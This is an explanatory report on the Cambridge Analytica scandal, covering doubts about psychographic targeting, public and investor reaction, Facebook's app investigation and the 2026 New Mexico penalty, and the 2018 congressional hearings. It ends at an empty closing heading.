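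In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The conversations shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So some persuasion lasts, but Cambridge Analytica used ads, which people mostly scroll past, rather than long conversations with each voter.

### What Cambridge Analytica did in 2016

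The ICO tried to reconstruct the firm's methods from the material it had seized and collected, including 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, wrote in her closing letter to Parliament in October 2020 that the firm's analysts had mostly downloaded free, widely used software, tried several standard kinds of model and kept whichever predicted best. She saw no proprietary technology in this. The firm claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which she thought was probably an exaggeration.

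The firm's models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but she judged that their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". This is a serious weakness because nearly all of the 30 million voters in Kogan's files were friends who had never taken the quiz. In internal messages, some staff doubted the predictions, and some worried that what the firm told the public did not match what it was doing.

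The firm calculated further scores from Kogan's data to find groups of similar people for political advertising. Some of these scores drew on likes for "the Bible", the National Rifle Association and "Obama the worst president in US history", the last of which suggests how a person would vote without any theory of personality.

Denham suspected that campaigners had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election, and she found signs that the firm had applied similar models to data from the Republican National Committee. But she could not establish from the digital evidence whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. Some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused interviews. Her staff were investigating how the firm handled personal data and did not try to measure whether its ads had changed votes.

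The people who ran the campaigns were dismissive of psychological profiling. In March 2017, a year before the scandal, The New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica's executives had conceded that they never used psychographics for Trump. The paper also reported that in an early test for Cruz, more than half the Oklahoma voters the firm had identified as his supporters preferred someone else. Brad Parscale, Trump's digital director, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that October that he had not used psychographics because he didn't think it worked. Cambridge Analytica's staff did more conventional work for him, such as polling and modelling voters.

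These accounts are self-interested, since campaign managers like to take credit for winning. But Parscale and the executives gave them before the scandal made a connection with Kogan's data embarrassing, and the executives were admitting that their most famous campaign had not used their best-known product.

The evidence on Brexit is clearer. Denham found that Cambridge Analytica's only involvement in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was some early enquiries and a limited analysis of membership data from UKIP, an anti-EU party. Kogan's files would have been no use there because they covered only American voters. But Simchon and colleagues state in their introduction that the firm was involved in Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave. The confusion may come from AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that worked closely with SCL and separately ran Facebook advertising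 for Vote Leave.

### The argument that sceptics go too far

Wylie told The Observer that the firm had profiled people and built models to "target their inner demons". He knew how those models began, but he left in 2014 and did not see the Trump campaign from the inside. Emma Briant, a propaganda researcher who had interviewed SCL executives, argues that people who look only at the Facebook data and the personality scores miss much of what the firm knew how to do, because SCL had worked on military influence campaigns before it worked on American elections. She could be right even if the scores were useless, but her claim is hard to test because a broader description of the firm's methods makes their effect harder to identify.

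Critics also dispute how the press reported Denham's findings. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) points out that her letter was a limited reply to a parliamentary committee, and that Brexit supporters presented it as clearing everyone of wrongdoing. The criticism is fair, since the letter does not support the headline of one media-policy institute's summary, IIC's *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). Denham had found poor data practices that would probably have led to further action against the firm if it had stayed in business.

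A stronger reason for caution is that campaigns can also win by keeping the other side's supporters at home. Kalla and Broockman studied which candidate people chose and noted that campaigns can affect turnout, so their result does not rule out such an effect. In September 2020, Channel 4 News reported that it had obtained a database from Trump's 2016 campaign, on which Cambridge Analytica staff had worked. The campaign had labelled 3.5 million Black Americans "Deterrence", which Channel 4 took to mean that the campaign hoped they would not vote. Trump's campaign rejected the report.

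If Channel 4 was right, this was an ugly use of voter data. But it would not show that psychographic targeting worked, because a campaign can sort people by race and likely party without knowing anything about their personalities. No one has shown how many people in the category stayed home because of an ad, either.

The election was close enough that a small effect could have mattered. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, and losing all three would have cost him the presidency. But almost anything else in the campaign could have mattered for the same reason. No public evidence establishes whom Cambridge Analytica reached in those states or how those people would otherwise have voted, and both would have to be known to credit the company with the result.

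### Why the answer matters for accountability

Facebook and Cambridge Analytica could have broken the law without changing a single vote, because the government's cases against them did not require proof that an ad had persuaded anyone. The FTC's cases concerned misleading statements to users. New Mexico's lawsuit, which led to a $25 billion penalty in October 2026, focused on what Facebook had told consumers about its data practices and its handling of misinformation and hate speech, according to Smalley (2026), in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*.

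Wylie made a similar point to British MPs in March 2018, when he accused the Brexit campaign of cheating. He said that an athlete caught doping loses the medal, and nobody debates how much the drug helped.

The public was nevertheless much more interested in the idea that a company had used personality profiles to put Trump in the White House. The Guardian's 2015 article, published when Cambridge Analytica's client was Cruz, had caused Facebook little trouble. By March 2018 the firm's best-known client was president. His election probably explains much of the difference in reaction, although the press by then also had a whistleblower, company documents and a figure of 50 million people.

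The attention helped bring Zuckerberg before Congress, but it also tied a well-documented case about data to the weak claim that profiling had changed votes. People who doubted that claim could then dismiss the whole affair, as some did after Denham's letter. The claim could also mislead anyone writing new rules. A ban on psychographic advertising, for example, would have left friend permissions in place.

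## How strong was the public pressure, and what did Facebook change in response?

Public pressure on Facebook was intense for a few weeks in the spring of 2018, but it did little lasting damage to the company's revenue or user numbers. In response, Facebook cut back the data that outside apps could collect. It also promised to investigate every app that had once had access to large amounts of data, and to tell the people affected by any misuse. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge found that this investigation was "willfully ineffective".

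### Investors and users

Daily Dot kept a running timeline of the scandal and added to it on ten of the first eleven days. Brian Acton, who had become a billionaire after selling WhatsApp to Facebook, told his Twitter followers, "It is time. #deletefacebook". Elon Musk took down the Facebook pages of SpaceX and Tesla, which had more than five million followers between them. Zuckerberg made no public comment until March 21, when he apologised on CNN. Four days later he apologised again in full-page newspaper advertisements.

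Investors reacted quickly too. Facebook's market value fell from about $538 billion before the story broke to about $439 billion at one point on March 26, after the FTC confirmed that it was investigating. The shares were back at their old price by May 10, helped by strong quarterly results. They fell more sharply in late July, losing about a fifth of their value, or $120 billion, in a day after Facebook warned that its revenue growth would slow. AdExchanger's *How Facebook Got Here, From The Dorm Room To The Data Scandals* attributes the slowdown partly to Facebook's data and privacy troubles. Facebook's finance chief also cited giving users more privacy choices, along with currency movements and a shift towards formats that earned less from advertising. The shares did not return to their July peak until January 2020.

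A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it is a poor measure of public anger. The recovery in May suggests investors did not expect fines or new laws to cost Facebook much.

Facebook's annual reports give these figures for the following years:

| Year | Revenue | Monthly users at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $40.7 billion | 2.13 billion |
| 2018 | $55.8 billion | 2.32 billion |
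| 2019 | $70.7 billion | 2.50 billion |
| 2020 | $86.0 billion | 2.80 billion |
| 2021 | $117.9 billion | 2.91 billion |

Facebook's revenue growth slowed from 37% in 2018 to 27% in 2019, but growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and nobody can say how much faster Facebook would have grown without the scandal. Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, more than its entire revenue in 2018, according to Fortune (2026). Its shares opened at $177 on the first trading day after the story broke and stood at about $564 in a price box in Fox Business's *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026).

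Facebook reported 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada in the first quarter of 2018 and 186 million in the last, so other users replaced any who left. The regional figures matter because most of the people affected were American, and worldwide totals could hide American users leaving. Daily Dot wrote that worried users were leaving "in droves", but gave no numbers. Facebook's European total fell by about four million in the middle of the year and then recovered, and the company blamed the dip on the EU's new data-protection law.

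Surveys seemed to show a stronger reaction. Pew Research Center's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) reports that 54% of adult users had adjusted their privacy settings in the previous 12 months, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. Among users under 30, 44% had deleted it. Deleting the app doesn't close an account, though, so people can still use Facebook in a browser.

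Pew ran the survey in late May and early June, so about nine of the 12 months it asked about came before the scandal. Engadget (2018) noted that it was unclear whether the figures were unusual. Breaks were already common in 2013, when Pew reported that 61% of users had at some point taken one of several weeks. MarTech's *Pew survey finds marked decline in Facebook user engagement since March* contrasts the 42% with an earlier finding that 74% of users visited every day. But someone who took a break in August could have been visiting daily again by March. Pew found that the share visiting daily was still 74% in early 2019.

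In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in late April 2018, about half of American users said they were using Facebook as much as before, a quarter said they were using it more, and the rest said they had cut back or left. These figures were also self-reported. The analytics firm Mixpanel, which tracked activity instead, told The Guardian in 2019 that likes, shares and posts had fallen by almost 20% since April 2018. People may therefore have kept their accounts and done less with them, although Mixpanel's figure does not separate the effect of the scandal from a decline in personal posting that reporters had noticed by 2016.

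### Opinion and lawsuits

Facebook lost a good deal of trust. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in March 2018, 41% of Americans said they trusted it to obey privacy laws, compared with 66% for Amazon and 62% for Google. People were more divided about regulation. In the Pew survey that asked about breaks from Facebook, 51% wanted more regulation of big technology companies, 38% wanted about the same amount and 9% wanted less. EPIC's *Pew Research Surveys* (2018) notes that Americans consistently tell pollsters they strongly support privacy. But none of this measures whether the issue would affect their votes, which matters more to a politician deciding what to spend time on.

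Lawsuits are a better measure of sustained pressure because they cost money to bring and to defend. By the end of 2018, Facebook faced at least 55 over the affair, 39 of them from consumers, according to court figures in Insurance Journal's *Disclosure Protections May Not Apply to Some Facebook App Records* (2021). By the end of 2019, there were at least 65. Law firms have a financial incentive to sue a rich company, so the number of suits doesn't measure how many users were upset. But the suits continued long after the hashtag faded, and they later revealed much of what the public knows about Facebook's response.

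### What Facebook changed

Zuckerberg's plan of March 21 was to investigate old apps, restrict what developers could collect and make it easier for users to see which apps had their data. Over the next eighteen months, Facebook made several changes:

- Access for apps: In April 2018, in the same post that gave the figure of 87 million, Schroepfer announced that apps could no longer see the guest lists of events or the member lists of groups. Apps that people logged into with Facebook could no longer ask for their religious or political views, relationship status or work history. Facebook also stopped people from searching for users by phone number or email address, because scrapers had used this to collect public profiles.
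- Rules for developers: Facebook's head of product partnerships, Archibong (2019), in *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation*, wrote that apps of little use, "like personality quizzes", might no longer be allowed. Apps could request data only to improve the user's experience meaningfully, and Facebook could withdraw access that a developer had not used for 90 days. It planned to review every active app with more than basic data once a year.
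- Privacy controls: Users got a simpler settings menu, a way to remove many apps at once and an easier way to download their own data. By June 2018, 9% of American users had downloaded theirs, according to Pew Research Center.
- Political advertisements: In May 2018, Facebook opened a public archive of political ads in the United States.

Facebook's new restrictions on apps were substantial, and the company made them much faster than Congress could have passed a law. They closed several routes to people's data that were still open. They were not needed to stop another app from collecting friends' data as Kogan's had, because Facebook had already ended friend permissions for most apps in 2015.

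The ad archive was less of a response to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook had promised it in October 2017, after it emerged that Russian operatives had bought political ads on the site, and senators had already introduced a bill to require something similar. The archive let anyone look up who had paid for an ad, but for years it gave little information about whom the advertiser had chosen to target, which was what people most wanted to know about Cambridge Analytica.

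### What researchers lost

The same restrictions cut off many outside academics who had used Facebook's interfaces for public pages and groups to study political campaigns, rumours and extremist movements. Netvizz, a free tool that many social scientists used to collect posts from public pages, lost much of its access and eventually closed. Axel Bruns, a media scholar, called the wider loss of access the "APIcalypse" and argued that platforms were using the scandal as an excuse to shut out critical research.

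Facebook had reason to be careful with academics, since Kogan was one. It also banned myPersonality, the Cambridge quiz app behind the best-known studies of likes and personality. Archibong wrote that the app had shared information with researchers and companies with only limited protections, and that its operators had refused an audit. But counting posts on a politician's public page posed a much smaller privacy risk than copying the profiles of someone's friends.

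Facebook offered a replacement in April 2018 through Social Science One, a partnership that would give approved academics access to data on the links people shared. The main dataset did not arrive until February 2020. In 2021, Facebook told researchers that it had mistakenly left about half of its American users out of the data, which cast doubt on studies that used it.

Another dispute concerned the ad archive, one of Facebook's own reforms. Researchers at New York University had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw, partly to check what the archive was missing. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, citing its obligations under a privacy settlement with the FTC. The acting head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith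 research in the public interest.

### The search for other Cambridge Analyticas

Facebook's most ambitious promise was to find out what other developers had done with the data they took before 2015. *Facebook subpoenas reveal broad scope of Massachusetts probe into app data collection* (Swift, 2021) quotes Zuckerberg's post of March 21, 2018, which said Facebook would investigate all apps that had had access to "large amounts of information" and "conduct a full audit of any app with suspicious activity". If it found developers who had misused identifiable data, it would "ban them and tell everyone affected by those apps". Zuckerberg repeated the promise in his newspaper advertisements and in Congress.

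Facebook called the project the App Developer Investigation and hired the law firm Gibson Dunn & Crutcher to lead it. The team listed apps that had had access to a lot of data, looked more closely at possible problems, and then suspended or banned developers. In April 2018, Facebook suspended CubeYou, a data analytics company, after CNBC reported that the company had collected data through quizzes labelled as academic research and sold it to marketers. CubeYou denied the allegations.

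A year before its September 2019 update, Facebook had suspended only about 400 apps, according to CPO Magazine. In the update, Archibong wrote that the investigation had covered millions of apps and that Facebook had suspended "tens of thousands". Claims Journal (2020) reported that court documents unsealed in Massachusetts on the day of the update put the number at 69,000.

The larger number is less impressive than it looks. All of the suspended apps came from about 400 developers, or roughly 170 each. Archibong acknowledged that many were test versions that had never gone live, and that Facebook had suspended many others because their developers did not answer its questions. AppleMagazine's *Facebook Suspends Thousands Of Apps But User Impact Unclear* (2019) reports that the vast majority of suspensions did not follow a serious investigation. Facebook had banned only a few apps outright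 and said it had confirmed no misuse beyond the cases it had already disclosed.

Outsiders had difficulty checking this. Massachusetts' attorney general, Maura Healey, opened an investigation in March 2018 and that November demanded the names of the apps and developers that Facebook had found suspicious. Facebook withheld much of the material, and she went to court in August 2019, according to Judge Davis's *Decision and Order Regarding Attorney General's Petition to Compel Compliance*. Facebook argued that the findings were legally privileged because its lawyers had led its own investigation in expectation of lawsuits. Davis rejected most of this argument in January 2020.

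The state's highest court reversed part of Davis's decision in March 2021, as a case summary on Justia explains. It held that most of the requested documents were "work product", meaning material prepared for litigation, and sent the case back so that the lower court could separate facts from lawyers' opinions, which get much stronger protection. EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Court Rules Facebook Cannot Shield All Information on Apps* (2021) presents the ruling as a defeat for Facebook, because the court held that the company might have to hand over facts it had discovered.

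Facebook told users that the investigation would reveal who had misused their data, then told a court that the findings were confidential legal work. An investigation can both inform users and serve as legal work, but claiming confidentiality made it much harder for Facebook to keep its promise to users. By August 2021, it had still not published the final results.

### The slides and the senators' letter

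In early 2023, a court in a privacy lawsuit unsealed slides that Facebook staff had prepared in 2018 as an interim update on the investigation. Nearly 87,000 developers in China and 42,000 in Russia had access to user data through the older version of Facebook's interfaces, according to Fung's *US senators seek answers from Meta on whether user data was accessed*. Facebook had never had permission to operate in China. The slides also mentioned a "significant number of seemingly Russian developers" in Iran.

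These numbers show how many people had access, not whether any of them misused it. Many were probably making games or other ordinary apps. But the slides included a warning that some of the countries were known to collect data for intelligence purposes, and Facebook had not told the public how many developers there were.

On February 6, 2023, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Marco Rubio, wrote to Zuckerberg (Senator Mark Warner, *Warner & Rubio Question Meta on Internal Documents Revealing Developers in China*, 2023). They said they were "startled", because Facebook had met their staff repeatedly in 2018 to discuss Chinese device-makers' access to data but had not mentioned the much larger group of developers in China. They asked what information the developers could reach, how many Americans it concerned and whether Facebook had complete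 logs of what the developers had taken. They also asked what Facebook counted as "suspicious activity" and how many apps had received the full audit Zuckerberg had promised.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told CNN that the documents were "an artifact from a different product at a different time" and that the company had long since restricted access. That was a reasonable answer about the software, but the senators were asking about data that had already left Facebook. Meta would not tell CNN whether the investigation was still going or how many apps it had reviewed since 2018.

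Kint (2026) writes in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* that the letter got little attention and that Meta had fought to keep the slides sealed. Kint runs a trade association for publishers that compete with Meta for advertising.

### "Willfully ineffective"

The fullest public examination of the investigation came at a trial in New Mexico in September 2026. A former Facebook employee testified that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost had weakened it (Law360, *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*). An expert witness said that Facebook had closed its inquiries into dubious developers without taking action (Law360, *Facebook Third-Party Apps Took User Data, Jury Told*).

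Meta's lawyer, Dane Butswinkas, told jurors that Facebook had investigated suspicious apps and greatly improved its safeguards. In his closing argument, he said the state had five years to look for misuse but identified only two data breaches (ABC News, *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico*, 2026). He said jurors had heard of only one other case like Cambridge Analytica.

The jury found that Meta had wilfully made 26 false statements, including some about the investigation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Judge Francis Mathew imposed a $25 billion penalty in his October judgment. Smalley reports that he blamed what had gone wrong on pressure from senior leaders to keep costs down, weak enforcement, poor investigative techniques and a concern to avoid setting a precedent for future inquiries. He also found that Facebook knew when it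 made the promise that it could not investigate so thoroughly or make developers delete the data, largely because it had kept poor records and had not vetted developers.

According to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, Mathew wrote that Facebook had told users about only two apps out of thousands. One was Kogan's, and the other was presumably myPersonality, since Facebook had said in August 2018 that it would notify that app's roughly four million users. Yet apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans, about three times the state's estimate for Kogan's app.

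Meta says it will appeal. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the company was "confident we will prevail" (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026) and called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". A higher court may reject the judgment, but Mahoney's argument is about the law, and Facebook's own 2019 update supports part of the judge's criticism of the investigation. Facebook's poor records also weaken Butswinkas's point that the state had found only one other case, because they would have made further cases hard to find.

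### Why a promise was not enough

Zuckerberg's promise left the terms of the investigation to Facebook. The company decided what counted as suspicious, chose the law firm, kept the results to itself and could stop when it no longer wanted to pay for the work. Five years later, two senior senators still had to ask what Facebook had meant by "suspicious". A binding rule requiring the same investigation would have had to define which apps Facebook must examine, set a deadline and specify who would check the work, and it would have carried a penalty for doing the work badly.

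New Mexico could sue over the promise under its law against deceptive practices, but only after the fact, and it had to prove that Facebook had misled people. The $25 billion penalty does not itself require Meta to finish the audit or notify anyone else, and it gives companies a reason to be vaguer next time. If Zuckerberg had said only that Facebook was looking into the matter, the state would have had a harder case about the investigation, even if Facebook had done the same work.

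In 2019, a new settlement with the FTC made Facebook's dealings with developers partly subject to a binding rule. Developers had to certify every year that they complied with Facebook's policies. Facebook could have dropped its own ban on pointless personality quizzes at any time, but it would have risked a penalty if it had stopped requiring the annual certifications.

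## What did the 2018 congressional hearings examine, and what did they find out?

The 2018 hearings made Facebook explain itself in public and brought out some new facts. Facebook supplied most of these in writing about two months after Zuckerberg testified. The hearings did not establish who at Facebook decided in 2015 not to tell users. The committees could have demanded Facebook's internal documents before questioning Zuckerberg, but they relied mainly on news reports and what the company volunteered.

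### Two days with Zuckerberg

On April 10, 2018, Zuckerberg appeared before a joint hearing of the Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees, whose 44 members made up nearly half the Senate. According to the U.S. Senate's *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2019), the official record, each senator had five minutes, and the Judiciary chairman, Chuck Grassley, said at the start that there would be no second round. Forty-one senators spoke over about five hours. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Facebook* (2018), a preliminary transcript, covers the next day's hearing, which began at 10 a.m. The committee's 55 members had four minutes each. The hearing lasted roughly five hours, according to The Hill's *Live coverage*.

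The short turns suited Zuckerberg because a long answer used up the questioner's time, and the next member usually changed the subject. When Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked about people making money from users' information, Zuckerberg offered to explain how Facebook's system for outside apps worked. That system was central to the scandal, but Durbin had three minutes left and asked for the explanation in writing. Facebook's written reply described its privacy tools and did not say who had made money.

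Members of both parties doubted that users understood what they had agreed to. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Zuckerberg, "Your user agreement sucks." Zuckerberg accepted that most people probably did not read all of it. Senators also asked about Facebook's tracking of logged-out users and about competition. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked what equivalent service he could join if he was unhappy with Facebook. Zuckerberg listed several kinds of competitor but named no equivalent.

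Democrats asked most of the questions about Russian interference in the 2016 election, while Republicans were more interested in whether Facebook suppressed conservative opinions. The Washington Times (2018) reports that House Republicans pressed this charge repeatedly the next day. Grassley and another Republican, Thom Tillis, also pointed out that Barack Obama's 2012 campaign had used an app that collected data on its users' friends. The comparison is fair for the friends, who had not agreed to the collection in either case. It is weaker for the people who installed the apps, because Obama's supporters knew they were helping a campaign and Kogan's quiz-takers did not.

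At least a dozen senators asked about new laws or regulation. Zuckerberg said the real question was what the right regulation would be. He was agreeable but resisted making commitments. He told Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that he supported opt-in consent in principle, but was not sure that children under 16 needed a law to guarantee it. He backed a bill on disclosing who pays for online political ads, but would not promise to come back and argue for it. Senator Kennedy warned him that many bills were coming and added, as a threat, "It is up to you whether they pass or not."

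Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked whether users had left Facebook in large numbers. Zuckerberg said they had not. Johnson concluded that users seemed less worried than Congress, so their reluctance to give up Facebook became an argument against regulating it.

### Good questions, missed chances and deferred answers

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had brought the terms of service for Kogan's app. They allowed GSR to "sell" and "licence" users' data, although they described the app's purpose as research and personality predictions. Zuckerberg had never seen them. He said Facebook's app review team was responsible for checking such terms and nobody had been fired over it. He conceded that Facebook should have known the terms conflicted with its rules. His concession damaged the company's claim that Kogan had simply deceived it.

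Blumenthal also put into the record a letter from Sandy Parakilas, who had led the team that enforced Facebook's data rules for developers in 2011 and 2012. Parakilas wrote that the rules gave Facebook the right to audit a developer's stored data, but that he could not recall a single such audit in his 16 months there. Facebook's failure to inspect anyone's computers after December 2015 therefore looks like normal practice.

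The 2012 consent order required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their information with third parties beyond what their settings allowed. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican whose subcommittee oversaw the FTC, asked how roughly 300,000 people could consent on behalf of 87 million. Zuckerberg replied that Facebook had explained how its platform worked and that the friends "did consent to it" when they signed up. On this view, joining Facebook meant agreeing to whatever a friend's app might collect. His argument would have been stronger if he had cited the order's exception for sharing that another user initiates.

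Kamala Harris, then a senator from California, asked who had decided not to tell users in December 2015. Zuckerberg said he did not remember a conversation about it. After several more questions, he accepted that Facebook had made such a decision because it wrongly believed Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had deleted the data, but he did not know when. Harris moved on to Russian propaganda and ran out of time without learning who had made the decision. Zuckerberg also admitted to Bill Nelson of Florida that the company had not told the FTC.

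Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, spent his five minutes on political bias. He wrongly said that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields Facebook from lawsuits over users' posts only if it is a "neutral public forum". The law has no such requirement, and it expressly protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith. Zuckerberg did not know the statute well enough to correct him, but Facebook later did so in writing.

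Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether "e-mailing within WhatsApp" about the film *Black Panther* would bring him ads for it. Zuckerberg could easily say no, because WhatsApp messages are encrypted and Facebook cannot read them. Schatz was trying to find out whether the two services' computers exchanged information without a person looking at it, and they did exchange some. WhatsApp had announced in 2016 that it would share users' phone numbers and other account information with Facebook, partly to improve ads. A question about account information would have been much harder to dismiss.

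*Fact-checking Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg's congressional testimony* (Greenberg, 2018) found the House's questions more pointed. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for a yes or no on changing Facebook's default settings to minimize data collection. Zuckerberg said the issue was too complex for a one-word answer. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, got him to confirm that Facebook collected data on people who had never joined. Zuckerberg said this was for security. Entrepreneur highlighted his disclosure to Anna Eshoo of California that his own data was among the information sold.

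Zuckerberg often promised that his team would follow up. The U.S. Senate record contains later written answers to questions from at least 19 of the 41 senators. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether Facebook could track people's browsing after they had logged off, and Zuckerberg said he wanted to be sure he got the answer right. Facebook later confirmed that it could. Whenever someone opened a page with a Facebook "Like" button, Facebook's servers logged the visit, even if the person was logged out or had never had an account. The company added that the Senate Commerce Committee's own website sent information about its visitors to Google.

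No chief executive can know every technical detail, and it is better to answer later than to give wrong information. But users had been suing Facebook over this practice since 2011, so it is hard to believe that nobody had prepared him for the question.

### What committees can do, and what these ones did

A congressional committee can invite a witness or issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Someone who defies a subpoena can face prosecution for contempt or a court order to comply. A committee can also put witnesses under oath, which makes a deliberate lie perjury, although knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath. After a hearing, members can send the witness written questions, called questions for the record. But a committee cannot fine a company or order it to change its conduct.

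In April 2018 the committees took the milder course of inviting Zuckerberg to testify, and Grassley did not swear him in before his opening statement. Graham had a leaked memo in which Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth defended connecting people even if it helped terrorists, but senators otherwise relied mostly on press reports and public documents. In its cover memo for the follow-up questions, *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2018), the Senate Commerce Committee asked for the answers in one document so that it could print them.

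The committees had a practical reason to question Zuckerberg before obtaining Facebook's files. Companies can argue over a demand for documents for months, and the hearings took place less than four weeks after the story broke. A committee that waited for the files would have lost most of the public's attention. Either committee could still have obtained the files after the April hearings and called him back, but neither did so that year.

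Facebook sent the two Senate committees more than 450 pages of written answers in June, responding to about 2,000 questions by its own count, and sent the House committee another 747 pages at the end of the month. These answers contained more new information than the testimony did:

- Device makers: Facebook had shared user data with 52 companies that made phones, other hardware or software, including Huawei of China. The New York Times had reported on many of these partnerships a few weeks earlier.
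- Extra time for apps: Facebook had given 61 companies, including the dating app Hinge, up to six more months of access to friends' data after the 2015 cut-off.
- Tracking of devices: Facebook collected details such as a phone's battery level, the names of apps and files, nearby Wi-Fi points and the movements of a computer mouse. It said that mouse movements helped it tell people from bots.
- Kogan's buyers: Zuckerberg had testified that Kogan also sold the data to "a couple of other firms". Facebook now wrote that, by Kogan's account, only SCL and Cambridge Analytica had paid him.

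Other answers were close to useless. Graham had asked Facebook to propose some regulations, and Zuckerberg had agreed. Facebook's reply contained no proposals. The company wrote that it was "generally not opposed to regulation" and would be happy to comment on other people's bills. Blumenthal and Markey received the same four sentences in response to different questions.

### Statements that did not hold up

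Several of Zuckerberg's answers to senators later proved wrong or incomplete:

| What he told the Senate | What he left out or what emerged later |
|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica was not advertising on Facebook in 2015, so there was nothing to ban | He corrected this after a break: the firm had become an advertiser later that year |
| Since 2014, apps could no longer collect data about users' friends | Existing apps could do so until 2015, and the 61 companies for longer |
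| Users had "complete control" over who saw what they shared | Device makers could obtain some of it, and the FTC later charged Facebook with deceiving users about their control |
| He knew of no other case in which Facebook had failed to respect privacy settings | The FTC had alleged such failures in 2011, and in 2013 Facebook disclosed a bug that had exposed about six million users' contact details |
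| Facebook bought Instagram because its developers were talented and shared its values | In a 2012 email, Zuckerberg gave neutralising a potential competitor as one of his reasons |

The items in the table are not all equally serious. Zuckerberg volunteered the correction about Cambridge Analytica and qualified his answer on privacy settings as his understanding. Facebook argued that the device makers, unlike Kogan, were not outsiders because they had acted on its behalf and under its control. Greenberg found that Zuckerberg generally kept to the literal truth but tended to leave out important details, which fairly describes most of the items.

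Graham asked a good question about Instagram in 2018, but he had to accept the answer because he did not have the Instagram emails. A House Judiciary subcommittee investigating competition obtained and published them in 2020. In the exchange, Facebook's finance chief asked whether the point of buying such companies was to neutralise a competitor, acquire talent or improve Facebook's own products. Zuckerberg chose the first and third. Less than an hour later, he wrote that he had not meant to suggest buying companies to stop them competing.

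### The other hearings of 2018

Wylie told the Senate Judiciary Committee on May 16 that discussions at Cambridge Analytica about discouraging Black Americans from voting had helped persuade him to leave. Channel 4 News reported on the Trump campaign's "Deterrence" category more than two years later. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist, told the same hearing that he doubted the firm's targeting had been effective, an early public warning that claims about psychological profiling went beyond the evidence. Nelson had wanted to "haul Cambridge Analytica in", but the firm had closed two weeks before the hearing and Nix did not appear.

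Kogan told Moran's subcommittee on June 19 that his personality scores were too inaccurate to be much use for targeting ads. He had an obvious interest in making the data sound harmless, although the British regulator later reached a similar view of the models' accuracy. The hearing also covered Facebook's arrangements with device makers, which Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said were inconsistent with the company's promises of user control. The public could watch the hearing, but the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cambridge Analytica and Other Facebook Partners* (2025), was not printed for almost seven years.

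House Republicans had a different complaint, about how social networks removed or demoted posts, and the House Judiciary Committee held hearings on it in April and July. The committee's *Facebook, Google and Twitter* (2018) is the record of the July session. The hearings added little about how Facebook handled personal data, and they helped shift Congress's attention from privacy to political speech, on which the parties wanted opposite things.

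The Senate Intelligence Committee questioned Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, and Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, under oath on September 5. It left an empty chair for Google, which had not agreed to send its most senior executives. Sandberg admitted that Facebook had been too slow to spot Russian interference and act on it. The committee learned more from data on the Russian accounts, which it had obtained from the companies and passed to outside researchers. In December, the researchers published two detailed reports on how the operation had worked and whom it had targeted. The committee came closer than any other congressional inquiry that year to checking what the companies said against their own records.

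In the autumn, the Senate Commerce Committee turned to a possible federal privacy law. On September 26 it heard from Amazon, Apple, AT&T, Charter, Google and Twitter, all of which said they could support one. On October 10 it heard from the head of the European Union's data-protection board, the Californian who had campaigned for that state's new privacy law, and two advocates. The hearings showed how far the companies had moved towards accepting a federal law, but also exposed a dispute over whether it should override stronger state laws. That dispute later helped to stall the bills.

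Two days before the October session, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had found a flaw in its social network, Google+, in March 2018 but had not disclosed it. The flaw had exposed private data on up to 500,000 users to outside apps. Google said it had found no evidence of misuse. Staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosure would invite comparisons with Cambridge Analytica and "almost guarantees Sundar will testify before Congress". Fear of a hearing had therefore given Google a reason to hide the flaw. Google's privacy chief had testified in September without mentioning the flaw.

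Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, testified before the House Judiciary Committee on December 11. Republicans asked mostly about bias in search results. Members also asked about location tracking and a censored search engine for China, which Pichai said Google had no current plans to launch. When one congressman complained about something that had appeared on his granddaughter's iPhone, Pichai explained that another company made the phone.

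### Were the hearings just theatre?

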